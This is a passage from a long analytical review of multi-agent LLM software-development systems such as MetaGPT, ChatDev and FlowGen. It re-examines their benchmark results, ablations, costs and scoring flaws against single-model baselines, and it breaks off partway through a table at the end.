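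The paper's scores for SoftwareDev differ between two tables, though both put MetaGPT far ahead of ChatDev. The first gives MetaGPT 3.75 and ChatDev 2.25. The second, which rates the seven tasks individually, gives averages of 3.9 and 2.1. The first table's scores cannot be averages of seven whole-number ratings (7 × 3.75 is 26.25), and Hong and colleagues don't explain where they come from.

The disagreement over human fixes is more serious. Across all 70 tasks, MetaGPT without executable feedback averaged a rating of 3.36 and 0.51 fixes, not counting programs that failed outright. In the comparison with ChatDev, the same version averaged 2.25 fixes. The choice of tasks and the exclusion of failures may explain part of the difference, but 0.51 is also lower than the 0.83 for MetaGPT with executable feedback. These numbers are weak support for the claim that running the code saves people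 most of the repair work, though the claim is plausible.

Hong and colleagues also say that MetaGPT completed 100% of its tasks. An earlier version of their paper gives a success rate of 79.48% across the 70 tasks, after up to three fixes per program. In that version, they ran each system five times and reported the best result. If they did the same for the final comparison, the scores are better than a user should expect from one run.

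Three other systems (AutoGPT, AgentVerse and a LangChain agent) received the lowest rating, 1, on all seven tasks. AutoGPT is a general-purpose agent that breaks a goal into steps and carries them out. The AgentVerse system was a team with a writer, a tester and a reviewer. The third agent was built with LangChain, a toolkit for language-model applications, and could run Python, so it was the closest in the comparison to a single coding agent.

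Its failure is weak evidence against single agents. According to the earlier version of the paper, it used AutoGPT's general procedure with a Python interpreter added, and it failed to use the interpreter's error messages. AutoGPT itself marked a task as finished once it had saved a result, without checking it. GPT-4 could solve four fifths of the HumanEval problems in one call, so a system that couldn't produce a working snake game with GPT-4 was probably badly set up for programming. The researchers could have tested this by asking GPT-4 directly for each of the seven programs, but they report no such test.

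### Tokens per line of code

Hong and colleagues define "productivity" as the number of tokens a system uses per line of code it writes, so a lower number is better. MetaGPT scored 124.3 and ChatDev 248.9. MetaGPT used 62% more tokens per program, but it scored better because its programs were more than three times as long.

This measure favors longer programs, but a user wants one that works. If two systems each use 20,000 tokens to build the same game, one in 100 lines and the other in 200, the second appears twice as productive. The extra lines may contain useful features, but they may equally be repetition or unnecessary structure that somebody will have to maintain. Two of the seven requests in the comparison, for the spreadsheet viewer and the customer database, ask for a program that is concise and "not over-designed", so a system that followed this instruction well would get a worse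 score.

Another experiment in the paper has the same problem. The researchers wrote longer requests for five SoftwareDev tasks, averaging 42 words instead of 13, and gave both kinds to MetaGPT. The longer requests increased token use by 4% and program length by 44%, so tokens per line fell from 163.8 to 118.0, which the researchers count as an improvement. Executability rose slightly, from 3.8 to 4.0, but the programs needed more human fixes, 1.6 on average instead of 1.2.

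A more useful measure would be the total cost of all runs divided by the number of programs that do what the user asked. It would include the cost of failed attempts, and writing longer programs would not improve it. MetaGPT's average of $1.12 per project across the 70 tasks is a starting point, but it covers failed and successful projects alike.

### Removing roles from the team

Hong and colleagues ran an ablation on MetaGPT, removing roles to find out what each contributed. They used two games, Brick Breaker and the board game Gomoku, in which players try to place five pieces in a row. The full team had four roles and no QA engineer, so the experiment didn't measure what that role adds.

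In the final paper, average executability rises from 1.0 for an engineer alone to 4.0 for the full team, and human fixes fall from 10 to 2.5. The earlier version gives results for each game, graded in words that correspond to the final paper's four-point scale.

| Team | Brick Breaker | Gomoku |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Engineer | Failure, 8 fixes | Failure, 12 fixes |
| Engineer, product manager | Runs, 4 fixes | Runs, 9 fixes |
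| Engineer, product manager, architect | Mostly as expected, 2 fixes | Runs, 6 fixes |
| Engineer, product manager, project manager | Runs, 2 fixes | Runs, 5 fixes |
| All four | Perfect, 1 fix | Mostly as expected, 4 fixes |

The engineer alone produced two games, and neither worked, even after 8 fixes to one and 12 to the other. Adding the product manager got both games running, and the full team did best on both. The full team cost about 50% more than the engineer alone, averaging $1.39 per game instead of $0.91.

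The full team's grades in this table would average 3.5, not 4.0. The fixes average exactly 10 and 2.5, as in the final paper, so both versions probably describe the same runs. The researchers may have graded Gomoku again, or the 4.0 may be a mistake.

The pattern is consistent, and it is the paper's best evidence that the roles themselves are useful. But two games are a very small sample, especially for a system that can produce a good program on one run and a bad one on the next. Every team larger than one included the product manager, so the experiment can't show whether an architect would have been just as helpful without a requirements document.

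MetaGPT's engineer working alone is also a poor stand-in for a single coding agent. Its instructions were written for working from documents that it no longer has, so it may do worse than GPT-4 would if asked directly for a complete game.

The most important missing comparison is with a single GPT-4 agent that plans, writes, runs and repairs the game with the same token budget as the full team. If such an agent did as well, the separate roles would be unnecessary, even if planning and testing helped. Later researchers have compared MetaGPT with single models, but not on these two games.

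MetaGPT's ablation removes a role and its document together, so we can't tell how much of the benefit comes from having a design and how much from having a separate architect. It would also help to test one agent that writes the requirements and design itself before coding. A builder who needs only the design can get it from one agent and avoid the handoffs.

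## What each stage adds or costs

MetaGPT's role ablation covered only two games. Two later studies, with some of the same researchers, removed one stage at a time on much larger sets of tasks. Testing usually contributed the most to correctness, while requirements and design made little difference and sometimes lowered the score. In the more recent study, the full sequence of stages did clearly worse than direct prompting with two of three models. The third appeared to gain slightly, probably because something went wrong in its direct-prompting runs.

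### Three processes on short functions

*SOEN-101* (Lin, Kim and Chen, 2024) introduces FlowGen, in which GPT-3.5 plays a requirement engineer, an architect, a developer and a tester. FlowGen organizes these roles into three processes. Waterfall runs in order from requirements to testing. In test-driven development (TDD), the tester writes the tests before the developer writes the code. Scrum, an iterative method, adds meetings in which every role comments on the task and a "Scrum master" turns the discussion into a task list.

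In all three processes, other roles review each document, and the developer repairs code that fails the tester's tests. If the code still fails after three rounds, the whole process starts again, whereas MetaGPT's loop changes only the code.

The table gives average pass@1 over five runs. The benchmarks marked "ET" use the same problems with about 100 tests each.

| Process | HumanEval | HumanEval-ET | MBPP | MBPP-ET |
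| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Direct prompting | 64.4% | 49.8% | 77.5% | 53.9% |
| Waterfall | 69.5% | 59.4% | 76.3% | 51.1% |
| TDD | 69.8% | 60.0% | 76.8% | 52.8% |
| Scrum | 75.2% | 65.5% | 82.5% | 56.7% |

Waterfall and TDD helped on HumanEval but not on MBPP, and only Scrum beat direct prompting on all four benchmarks. CodeT, a method without roles, has the model write several programs and tests, then keeps the program that passes the most tests. It did about as well as Scrum, and Lin and colleagues found no significant difference between the two on three of the four benchmarks.

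They then removed each activity in turn. The next table gives the change in percentage points for waterfall, TDD and Scrum, in that order.

| Activity removed | HumanEval | MBPP |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Requirements | −1.2, −2.9, +1.0 | +0.7, +1.9, −1.9 |
| Design | −1.2, −2.9, +1.0 | −1.6, +1.2, +0.9 |
| Code review | −2.4, −0.5, −2.0 | +0.5, +1.0, +0.2 |
| Testing | −39.0, −11.9, −14.2 | −23.7, −17.3, −26.5 |

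Without testing, the other stages made all three processes score below direct prompting on both benchmarks. Waterfall dropped to 30.5% on HumanEval, less than half the score of direct prompting. Adding testing raised scores above direct prompting on HumanEval.

Much of the damage from removing testing probably came from simple errors. Pylint, a tool that inspects code without running it, found 0.01 errors per ten lines in waterfall's HumanEval programs with testing and 0.18 without it. Its error category includes faults such as undefined names, which usually show up as soon as the program runs.

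Some of the remaining failures came from code that did more than the task required. One MBPP problem is to write a function that checks whether a dictionary is empty, but its test calls the function with a set. GPT-3.5's direct answer passed because it measured the length of its input, whatever the type. The waterfall and TDD versions rejected anything that wasn't a dictionary. They also renamed the function from `my_dict` to `is_dict_empty`, so the test couldn't find it.

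Lin and colleagues attribute such cases largely to flaws in the benchmark, and report that all three processes would score above 90% if those flaws were fixed. That is fair for the dictionary check, which follows the task's wording. But changing the function's name is an error in the generated code, because the task specified the original name and any other code calling the function would break.

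### Removing stages on whole classes

In November 2025, Shafin and colleagues adapted FlowGen's prompts to ClassEval's 100 class-writing tasks. Their four roles work in waterfall order. Two other roles comment on each document before its author revises it, and the developer can repair the code in up to three rounds after the tests run.

They compared direct prompting, the full sequence, and three versions that each leave out one stage. They used GPT-4o-mini, DeepSeek-Chat (the March 2025 version of DeepSeek-V3) and Claude 3.5 Haiku, and generated one class per task in each setting. The table gives the percentage of classes that passed all their tests and, in brackets, the percentage of individual methods that passed.

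| Workflow | GPT-4o-mini | DeepSeek-Chat | Claude 3.5 Haiku |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Direct prompting | 35 (68.5) | 46 (75.3) | 21 (36.9) |
| Full sequence | 21 (54.8) | 32 (62.6) | 22 (62.6) |
| No requirements | 23 (54.6) | 29 (65.5) | 24 (60.6) |
| No design | 21 (59.0) | 31 (67.9) | 29 (62.8) |
| No testing | 22 (54.6) | 19 (53.8) | 17 (43.4) |

The full sequence lowered class-level pass@1 from 0.35 to 0.21 for GPT-4o-mini and from 0.46 to 0.32 for DeepSeek. For Haiku, it rose from 0.21 to 0.22. These are relative changes of −40%, −30% and +5%, but the paper's abstract gives −37.8%, −39.8% and +9.5%. The abstract's figures match averages over all four staged versions, including the three with a stage missing. For DeepSeek, the calculation is

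(−30 − 37 − 33 − 59) / 4 = −39.75

The −59% comes from the version without testing, so the abstract makes the full sequence look worse for DeepSeek than it was.

With 100 tasks and one attempt at each, chance can move a score by several classes. If the runs are treated as independent samples, the standard error of the difference between two scores is about six classes, so differences of two or three classes are too small to interpret. GPT-4o-mini and DeepSeek each scored 14 classes lower under the full sequence, more than twice the standard error, and their method scores fell too.

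By that standard, the requirements stage had no detectable effect. Removing it changed the scores by +2, −3 and +2 classes. This is unsurprising because ClassEval's class skeletons leave a requirement engineer little to add.

Haiku got its best score without the design stage, completing 29 classes instead of 22. But its share of correct methods hardly changed, and a difference of seven classes could be chance. Without design, the share of correct methods rose by 4.2 points for GPT-4o-mini and 5.4 points for DeepSeek, but neither model completed more classes. The design stage may have done some harm here, but the evidence is weak.

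Testing was clearly useful for DeepSeek, which lost 13 classes without it. Haiku lost five classes and 19 points on methods. GPT-4o-mini lost nothing, although the paper's text describes the version without testing as the weakest for that model too. A testing stage can add several model calls per class without any benefit if the model writes poor tests or can't use the results.

### Haiku's missing classes

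Haiku's direct-prompting score is suspiciously low, which may explain why Haiku looks like an exception to the general loss. Its code caused a NameError, Python's error for an undefined name, in 51 of the 100 tasks under direct prompting and in three under the full sequence. Shafin and colleagues found that the class itself was missing in 49 of the direct-prompting cases. That number fell to two under the full sequence and to 17 under the version without testing. Under direct prompting, GPT-4o-mini had one missing class and DeepSeek had none.

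The model could write many of the other classes correctly, so it was probably able to write these too. It may have stopped too early or presented its code in a form that the evaluation script did not extract. The paper doesn't establish which of these happened.

A rough correction is to leave out the tasks with missing classes:

- Direct prompting: 21 correct out of 51, or 41%
- Full sequence: 22 correct out of 98, or 22%

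The corrected direct score falls between GPT-4o-mini's 35% and DeepSeek's 46%, about where one would expect Haiku. The same correction puts Haiku's method score at about 72% with direct prompting and 64% with the full sequence. Both corrections assume that the missing classes were no harder than the others. If so, the stages hurt Haiku much as they hurt the other models, and even its best version, which omits the design stage, remains well below 41%.

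The missing classes would still have been a problem for a user, and the staged workflow mostly solved it. But a script could check whether the answer contains the required class and rerun the model if it doesn't, which would cost far less than running four roles.

Some direct-prompting scores in other studies are also poor measures of a model's programming ability. FlowGen's direct-prompting baseline solved only 20–30% of HumanEval with two older versions of GPT-3.5, while its staged processes scored about the same with those versions as with newer ones.

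Liang, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Test-Driven Code Generation from Functions to Classes*, found a similar effect on ClassEval. With direct prompting, Gemini 3 Flash got 25% of the original classes right, and 57% after the researchers repaired the benchmark's faulty descriptions and tests. When a staged system greatly improves on a surprisingly weak baseline, its builder should read some of the baseline's failed answers before attributing the gain to the roles.

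### Code quality and complexity

Shafin and colleagues conclude that staged development produces cleaner, more maintainable code, based on results from SonarQube, a tool that searches code for likely faults and poor style. The table shows issues per 100 lines, where lower is better, for direct prompting and then for the full sequence.

| Kind of issue | GPT-4o-mini | DeepSeek-Chat | Claude 3.5 Haiku |
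| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Maintainability, overall | 2.25 → 2.19 | 2.02 → 2.08 | 1.66 → 1.74 |
| Consistency (following conventions) | 1.21 → 0.77 | 1.09 → 0.89 | 0.87 → 0.83 |
| Intentionality (clear, complete code) | 0.91 → 0.80 | 0.56 → 0.69 | 0.44 → 0.28 |
| Adaptability (easy to change) | 0.14 → 0.66 | 0.37 → 0.51 | 0.36 → 0.63 |

The full sequence hardly changed overall maintainability, because the code became more consistent but less adaptable, and the two effects mostly offset each other. The paper reports a 391% increase in adaptability issues for GPT-4o-mini, but from a low starting rate. They rose from one in about 740 lines to one in 150.

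Code from all three models had the fewest maintainability issues in the version without testing. For DeepSeek and Haiku, that version was also the least correct, so a low issue count is a poor reason to accept a program. Repairs may make code work but leave it somewhat less tidy.

FlowGen's results were more favourable. Code from all three of its processes had fewer Pylint errors and warnings than code from direct prompting with GPT-3.5. Design and code review also led the developer agent to handle more exceptions, so the program catches more errors instead of crashing. This can make software more reliable, but it also adds code the task may not need.

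Ashrafi (2026), in *How Generation Architecture Shapes Code Complexity in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, measured how such stages affect the complexity of code written by GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini for HumanEval. The study combined a coder with an analyst that plans, a tester that criticises the code without running it, and a debugger that runs it on sample tests supplied with the task. The measures of complexity included the length of the programs and the number of paths through them.

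Adding the analyst made the code more complex, as did adding the tester to a team that already had an analyst and a debugger, but adding the debugger to a lone coder did not. The six setups fell into two groups, and code from the more complex group scored 50–130% higher on the complexity measures. The extra complexity brought no advantage in pass@1.

Ashrafi's earlier study of 19 models found that adding this kind of tester to an analyst and coder generally lowered accuracy, while the debugger's benefit justified the resources it used. For a builder, it matters most whether a testing stage runs the code.

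### From missing code to wrong code

Shafin and colleagues also traced the failures to their causes. The table gives the number of failures with each cause, first under direct prompting and then under the full sequence. A class can fail for several reasons.

| Cause | GPT-4o-mini | DeepSeek-Chat | Claude 3.5 Haiku |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Missing code | 4 → 1 | 1 → 0 | 50 → 2 |
| Semantic failure | 35 → 51 | 29 → 52 | 18 → 43 |
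| Wrong form of output | 23 → 26 | 21 → 23 | 13 → 22 |
| Faulty input checks | 2 → 14 | 3 → 9 | 1 → 10 |

They describe a shift from structural faults, such as missing code, to semantic failures, in which the code exists but does the wrong thing. For Haiku, some of this shift was unavoidable. Tests can't expose faulty logic in a class that doesn't exist, so these faults could show up only after the stages had restored the missing classes.

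GPT-4o-mini and DeepSeek had hardly any missing code to begin with, so their semantic failures added to the total rather than replacing another kind of failure.

The semantic category is also broader than its name suggests. Of DeepSeek's 23 additional failures in it, 11 were syntax errors. Of GPT-4o-mini's 16 additional failures, ten violated explicit instructions in the task, which is worrying because the process begins by writing down the requirements.

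A similar change can occur without any roles. ClassEval-Pro found that logic errors made up 50% of the examined failures when a model wrote a whole class at once, and 67% when it started with the basic methods and built on them. Mismatches between methods became less common with the second approach. Writing methods in order seems to help them fit together, but it does not ensure that each one is correct.

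### Why the full sequence did worse

Shafin and colleagues suggest that rigid stages leave the models too little freedom to solve the problem, and that the roles add checks and structure that were not part of the task.

Under direct prompting, none of the models failed a task because of over-strict input checks. Under the full sequence, such checks caused nine of GPT-4o-mini's failures and six each for DeepSeek and Haiku. The design stage appears to be one source, since these numbers fell to six, four and two respectively without it. In FlowGen, removing design likewise reduced exception handling by 20–43%. The tester is a less likely source, because removing it did not consistently reduce over-strict checks and doubled them for DeepSeek.

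Over-strict checks can't explain the whole loss. Even if every class with such a check would have passed without it, GPT-4o-mini would have completed only 30 classes and DeepSeek 38, compared with 35 and 46 with direct prompting.

The broader claim about rigidity fits the results less well. If having too many stages were the main problem, removing one should recover much of the loss. For GPT-4o-mini and DeepSeek, removing a stage never recovered more than two of the 14 lost classes.

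A fixed procedure can also work well. Liang and colleagues had models identify which methods in a class depend on others, then write them one at a time. The model received each method's original description, the code written so far and human-checked tests, and could repair each method up to three times. On the corrected version of ClassEval, this raised the share of correct classes by 12 to 26 percentage points across eight models, including from 47% to 68% for DeepSeek-V3.

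This procedure is as strict as waterfall development. Its advantage probably comes from the information it gives the model, including tests that show exactly what each method should do. A staged team has to write its own tests, which may be wrong.

Some evidence suggests that a strictly one-way process is harmful. *Evaluating Classical Software Process Models as Coordination Mechanisms for LLM-Based Software Generation* (Ha, Kien and colleagues, 2025) used MetaGPT to build 11 small applications with each of three processes and four models, including GPT-4o-mini and DeepSeek. The table gives the median result for each process.

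| Process | Manual tests failed | Tokens used | Time |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Waterfall, with no return to earlier stages | 100% | 13,720 | 118 seconds |
| V-model, which pairs each stage with its own tests | 90% | 29,783 | 226 seconds |
| Agile, which repeats the stages in short cycles | 40% | 30,787 | 450 seconds |

The V-model used almost as many tokens as Agile, so the amount of text alone does not explain Agile's better result, though repetition may. The statistical evidence for a difference in failures was weak (p = 0.041), and Ha and colleagues call Agile's advantage tentative. The comparison applies only partly to the ClassEval experiment, because the waterfall process there did include reviews and repairs.

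### What the developer could see

A more specific explanation is that the developer in the ClassEval experiment worked from the design document, not the original task. The task's exact names, inputs and outputs therefore reached the developer only if both the requirements and the design preserved them.

This explanation fits GPT-4o-mini's violations of explicit instructions, which rose from two with direct prompting to 12 with the full sequence. Removing the requirements stage, and with it one of the rewrites, reduced them to seven. The explanation also fits the improvement in two models' method scores without the design stage.

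FlowGen's developer received much more context, including the requirements and the design, and the system sent the whole conversation with each prompt. FlowGen's waterfall process never scored more than 2.8 points below direct prompting, but its tasks were also easier and it used a different model.

*TraceDev* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) keeps track of requirements differently, by adding a validator role that links each one to the parts of the design and code that implement it. On detailed descriptions of a tourism system, TraceDev had a success rate of 53.6%, compared with about 23% for ChatDev and 19% for MetaGPT. TraceDev differs from both in other ways, so the validator may explain only part of the improvement.

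The simplest way to test the explanation would be to repeat the ClassEval experiment with the original task added to the developer's prompt.

### Faulty tasks and small models

Flaws in ClassEval may have exaggerated the loss. Liang and colleagues found incomplete descriptions, wrong data types and tests that depended on the time or chance. On the original benchmark, DeepSeek-V3 got 45% of classes right when it wrote each class in one go, close to the 46% in the staged experiment, but only 23% when it wrote one method at a time. On the repaired benchmark, the two approaches scored 47% and 46% respectively.

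Nearly all of the disadvantage of working in steps therefore came from faults in the tasks. A staged team could suffer in the same way, because each role builds on the previous role's interpretation of a faulty description. Shafin and colleagues ran their experiment before the repaired version came out, so some of the 14-class losses might disappear if the experiment were rerun on that version.

Model size is a less convincing explanation. GPT-4o-mini and Claude 3.5 Haiku are small models that may struggle to follow long documents, but DeepSeek-V3 is very large and lost as many classes as GPT-4o-mini.

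ClassEval-Pro also shows no simple relation between a model's size and how much a process helps it. Writing the basic methods first helped GPT-5.1 the most, made almost no difference to the largest Qwen3 model, and lowered Kimi-K2's score from 45.1% to 31.5%, although Kimi-K2 is one of the largest models compared. This is a good reason to test a process on the model that will use it.

All three models in the staged experiment are old. Newer models may pass details between stages more reliably, but they may also benefit less from a separate analyst or architect.

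## Staged teams compared with a single model

On the same programming tasks, staged teams usually did about as well as single models or somewhat worse, and they cost more. But ChatDev beat direct prompting by seven percentage points with one mid-sized model, and MetaGPT kept a small lead on short functions with a newer model than the one it was built for. MetaGPT also had the worst result in these comparisons, a score of zero on web applications, though much of that failure seems specific to MetaGPT.

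### What a fair comparison holds equal

If a team beats a single model, the roles may be the reason, but so may anything else that differs between the two. A fair comparison keeps five things the same:

- the model, since a team running on a stronger model would probably win without any roles
- the tools, since an agent that can run code will notice crashes that another agent can't see
- the tests, including the way the scoring script extracts code from a reply
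- the information that enters the system from outside, such as the task description and test results
- the token budget, since a single model with ten times the tokens could write ten programs and keep the best one.

The scoring method can affect results more than the choice of system. In *MASLab*, Huang, Ye and colleagues (2025) put more than 20 published methods into one codebase with the same inputs and settings. On a set of maths problems, AgentVerse scored 79.0% when a language model extracted and checked the answers, but 25.6% when a rule compared text. Another method fell from first place to tenth when the scoring changed.

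Information is harder to equalise. According to a result by Ao and colleagues, summarised in *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (Nechepurenko and Shuvalov, 2026), if two systems differ in their tools, the text they retrieve or the length of the record they work from, their scores alone can't show whether coordination or information made the difference. Nechepurenko and Shuvalov knew of no published multi-agent study that had kept all of these equal. A staged team deliberately gives each role less to read, so a comparison can only equalise what the system as a whole receives.

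If a staged team outperforms direct prompting, this shows only that extra work on a problem helps. Comparing the team with a single coding agent is a better test of whether the roles are needed, but most of the experiments below used direct prompting or something close to it.

### Forty-six web applications

In *E2EDev*, Liu, Huang and colleagues (2025) made the most detailed comparison on complete programs. They shortlisted 158 popular GitHub projects and kept 46 small web applications, including calculators, form managers and simple games. Language models drafted requirements and tests from each project's source code, and people corrected about a fifth of the requirements and half of the tests. The final set has 244 requirements and 703 tests.

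Each test describes a user's action and the expected response, and a script carries out the action in a real browser. In one project, a piano, the program must play the right sound file when the user clicks a key and highlight the key for 150 milliseconds. The script finds the key by a label in the page's code, clicks it and checks that the highlight appears and disappears.

In the test that the paper prints for this requirement, the step that should check the sound does nothing, so a silent piano would pass. The task description is also inconsistent. The label is `data-test-id` in the overview but `data-testid` in the requirement and the test, so a program that followed only the overview would fail. Every system received the same description and tests, so such flaws cast more doubt on the absolute scores than on the ranking.

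The main measure is requirement accuracy, the share of a project's requirements for which the program passes every test. If a program meets two of its five requirements and fails one test for each of the other three, it scores 40%.

Liu and colleagues ran six systems on six models: direct prompting, ChatDev, MetaGPT, the three-role self-collaboration team, MapCoder and GPT-Engineer. MapCoder's four agents recall similar problems, plan, write code and debug it. In GPT-Engineer, one model does some planning from the requirements and builds the project in a single pass. Unlike a full single coding agent, it doesn't repeatedly run and repair its code.

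The table gives requirement accuracy, averaged over three runs, and the cost per project.

| System | Claude Haiku 4.5 | Cost | GPT-4o | Cost |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Direct prompting | 48.69% | $0.015 | 45.95% | $0.016 |
| GPT-Engineer | 53.75% | $0.016 | 50.83% | $0.020 |
| Self-collaboration | 49.01% | $0.014 | 46.83% | $0.016 |
| MapCoder | 49.61% | $0.099 | 47.70% | $0.109 |
| ChatDev | 44.73% | $0.174 | 42.71% | $0.195 |
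| MetaGPT | 5.39% | $0.090 | 0.00% | $0.095 |

With both models, GPT-Engineer scored highest, about five points above direct prompting, and cost less than half a cent more. Self-collaboration and MapCoder were within two points of direct prompting, a difference no larger than the usual variation between runs. ChatDev scored three to four points lower and cost about 12 times as much.

The other four models give a more mixed picture. This table shows the change in requirement accuracy from direct prompting, in percentage points.

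| System | Qwen2.5-Max | Qwen2.5-72B | GPT-4o-mini | Qwen2.5-7B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Direct prompting | 43.3% | 35.8% | 44.8% | 22.4% |
| GPT-Engineer | +6.3 | +6.3 | −2.7 | +1.7 |
| Self-collaboration | −1.0 | +6.9 | −6.9 | −1.7 |
| MapCoder | +5.5 | +4.8 | −3.5 | −10.5 |
| ChatDev | +0.6 | +7.4 | −11.7 | −11.4 |
| MetaGPT | −41.7 | −35.8 | −44.8 | −22.4 |

The evidence for teams is strongest with Qwen2.5-72B. ChatDev scored highest, and all three teams other than MetaGPT clearly beat direct prompting. Liu and colleagues attribute ChatDev's success to this model's ability to follow instructions, which lets the agents finish their conversations in fewer turns. But self-collaboration came within 0.6 points of ChatDev at less than a tenth of the cost, so even here the long conversations added very little to the score.

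A model that scores well on its own may not score well in a team. With direct prompting, GPT-4o-mini did almost as well as GPT-4o, but its score fell by nearly 12 points in ChatDev. Qwen2.5-7B, the smallest model, lost half its score there. GPT-Engineer beat every team with five of the six models, the exception being Qwen2.5-72B.

### Where ChatDev's money goes

With GPT-4o, ChatDev averaged about 54,000 input tokens and 6,000 output tokens per project. Input accounts for about 69% of the cost at $2.50 per million input tokens and $10 per million output tokens, prices that reproduce the costs in the paper. Most of the money therefore goes toward resending instructions, code and earlier messages to the model.

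Some of this waste is avoidable. A ChatDev conversation should end when an agent replies with a single line in a fixed form. Liu and colleagues found that models often got the line slightly wrong, sometimes only by adding a space, so the conversation continued. Qwen2.5-7B often used up the limit of 20 turns on choosing a programming language. In code review, every model reached the maximum number of turns. A more tolerant check for the closing line would lower the factor of 12 without changing the roles.

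E2EDev also doesn't test whether staged teams can turn a vague request into requirements, which is one of the jobs they are meant to do. Its tasks describe each requirement in 64 words on average, down to the labels in the page's code, so a product manager agent has little to work out and many details it could drop. The results are relevant to a builder who has a detailed specification, but they can't show whether a team would do better with a request such as "make me a piano".

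### Why MetaGPT scored almost nothing

MetaGPT met no requirements with four of the six models, and with GPT-4o it passed 0.17% of the tests. Its programs probably either didn't work or worked in a form the tests couldn't use. Losing details between roles wouldn't explain such low scores on its own, because MetaGPT should still have passed many of the easier tests, as ChatDev did.

The set-up did put MetaGPT at a disadvantage. Liu and colleagues rewrote the prompts of self-collaboration and MapCoder, which were designed for Python, to produce web code, but they ran MetaGPT as published. In the original version of MetaGPT, the architect's design includes the name of a Python package, which doesn't suit a web page. But they also ran ChatDev unchanged, and it met 43% of the requirements.

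Two other systems help to rule out a general problem with the tests. OpenHands and SWE-Agent are widely used single coding agents that were not made for this kind of task. OpenHands normally gets feedback from a person, which Liu and colleagues did not allow. SWE-Agent normally repairs existing code, so they gave it a new prompt to build a program from scratch. OpenHands still scored 43.45% with Haiku 4.5 and 39.25% with GPT-4o, and SWE-Agent scored 44.73% and 40.83% with the same models. A system can evidently be poorly suited to E2EDev and still produce programs that the tests can operate.

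The two agents did worse than direct prompting with both models, and neither beat ChatDev. E2EDev therefore does not support the idea that a single coding agent is automatically better than a team, although it tested these agents outside their normal use.

Liu and colleagues also ran MetaGPT on HumanEval, which calls for Python. With GPT-4o it solved 45.7% of the problems, compared with 89.0% for direct prompting and 90.9% for ChatDev. In nearly 30% of its answers, the function had the wrong name because the roles that analyse the request and design the program had changed it. Those answers failed the tests even when the code was otherwise correct.

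Renaming explains at most part of the gap. Even if every renamed function had been correct, MetaGPT would have reached about 76%, well below direct prompting. As with FlowGen's renamed function, the renaming also isn't just a quirk of the tests.

Most systems scored about ten points lower on HumanEval-ET, which has more tests, than on HumanEval. MetaGPT fell much further, from 45.7% to 0.6% with GPT-4o and from 82.3% to 6.1% (135 solved problems to 10) with Qwen2.5-Max. Missed edge cases are unlikely to explain such a large drop when the other systems lost so little. A mismatch between MetaGPT's output and the HumanEval-ET test script is more likely, although Liu and colleagues do not discuss one.

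On the web projects, however, people who examined a sample of MetaGPT's programs found missing files and syntax errors, so many of the programs really were broken. The zero score is a good reason not to use that version of MetaGPT unchanged for web development, but it is weak evidence about staging in general. Results from ChatDev, MapCoder and self-collaboration are more useful for judging that.

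### The original MetaGPT on newer models

Mieczkowski and colleagues also had problems with misplaced files when they compared MetaGPT with LATTE, the team that can revise its own plan. They ran the original 2023 MetaGPT code with Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.2, and report that files ended up where the architect's design put them instead of where the task required them.

This probably contributed to MetaGPT's 6% accuracy on the library task, in which agents had to fill in six named files. A test that loads `sentiment.py` from one folder will fail if the engineer has put a working version in another. MetaGPT also averaged 707,000 tokens and 19 minutes on this task, compared with 98,000 tokens and two minutes for LATTE.

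The teams in this comparison had different information. LATTE's agents could run the supplied tests at any time. Two other teams, one with a leader and one made up of equals, received the latest test results at the start of every round. MetaGPT's roles worked from one another's documents. In the debugging task, where success meant passing a supplied set of tests, the team of equals scored 100% and MetaGPT scored 32%. Access to the test results may explain more of that gap than the roles do.

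Every system in the experiment was a team, so it can't show whether a single agent would have done better than any of them. Its practical lesson for builders is that a newer model does not fix a workflow that puts files in the wrong folder, so anyone adopting an old staged system should first check that its output fits the project.

### Problems that one model already solves

*Single-Agent versus Multi-Agent LLM Systems for Automated Programming* (Yu, Alégroth and colleagues, 2025) reports a controlled experiment comparing a single agent with a team of agents on 133 problems from LeetCode, a website for practising programming. The team had a problem analyser, a solution designer, a code executor and a solution verifier. Over three repetitions, the single agent averaged 98.50% and the team 97.74%.

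That is 131 problems against 130. The single agent failed only two problems on average, so even a perfect team could have done only slightly better. The experiment is therefore good evidence that teams are unnecessary for problems of this kind, though it only weakly supports the claim that they produce less correct code.

The team's code was slightly better in other ways, with 3.6% fewer lines and 4.8% lower cyclomatic complexity, a count of the separate paths through a program. This contrasts with Ashrafi's finding that adding an analyst made code more complex. But the team took four times as long, and Yu and colleagues conclude that such small gains did not justify the overhead.

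On short functions that leave more room for improvement, teams sometimes score higher than a single model and sometimes lower. Huang and colleagues compared single models with general-purpose teams, which don't have software roles, on HumanEval and MBPP. With Llama 3.3 70B, AgentVerse raised the HumanEval score from 85.4% to 87.8% and the MBPP score from 67.9% to 71.3%. With Qwen2.5-72B, it lowered the HumanEval score from 88.4% to 86.6% and raised the MBPP score by about a point. AutoGen, a system in which agents solve tasks through conversation, lowered Llama's HumanEval score from 85.4% to 51.2%, a change far larger than any of AgentVerse's gains.

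The best HumanEval result in that comparison, 93.9%, came from a single Qwen2.5-72B model prompted to reason step by step. That instruction takes only one sentence to add, so it makes sense to try it before assembling a team.

### Stronger models and the team advantage

A team makes up for weaknesses in its model, so it may help less when the model is better. Gao, Li and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Single-agent or Multi-agent Systems?* by rerunning published systems with Gemini 2.0 Flash. They conclude that the advantage of teams shrinks as models improve. For MetaGPT on HumanEval, they report an improvement of 3.0 points, down from 10.7 originally.

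The original figure is wrong. Gao and colleagues list the scores behind it as 67.0% and 87.7%, which are 20.7 points apart, and 87.7% is MetaGPT's score on MBPP, not HumanEval. MetaGPT scored 85.9% on HumanEval, and GPT-4 alone scored 81.2% in Hong and colleagues' reruns, so MetaGPT's original lead was closer to 4.7 points.

Comparing gains in points is also a little unfair to a team with a strong model, because the model alone leaves fewer failures to fix. The next table shows the share of the single model's failures that each team removed, using the corrected baseline for MetaGPT. For example, Gemini alone left 9.8% of the problems unsolved, and MetaGPT raised its score by 3.0 points, so it removed 31% of the failures (3.0 / 9.8).

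| Team and benchmark | Original model | Failures removed | Gemini 2.0 Flash | Failures removed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
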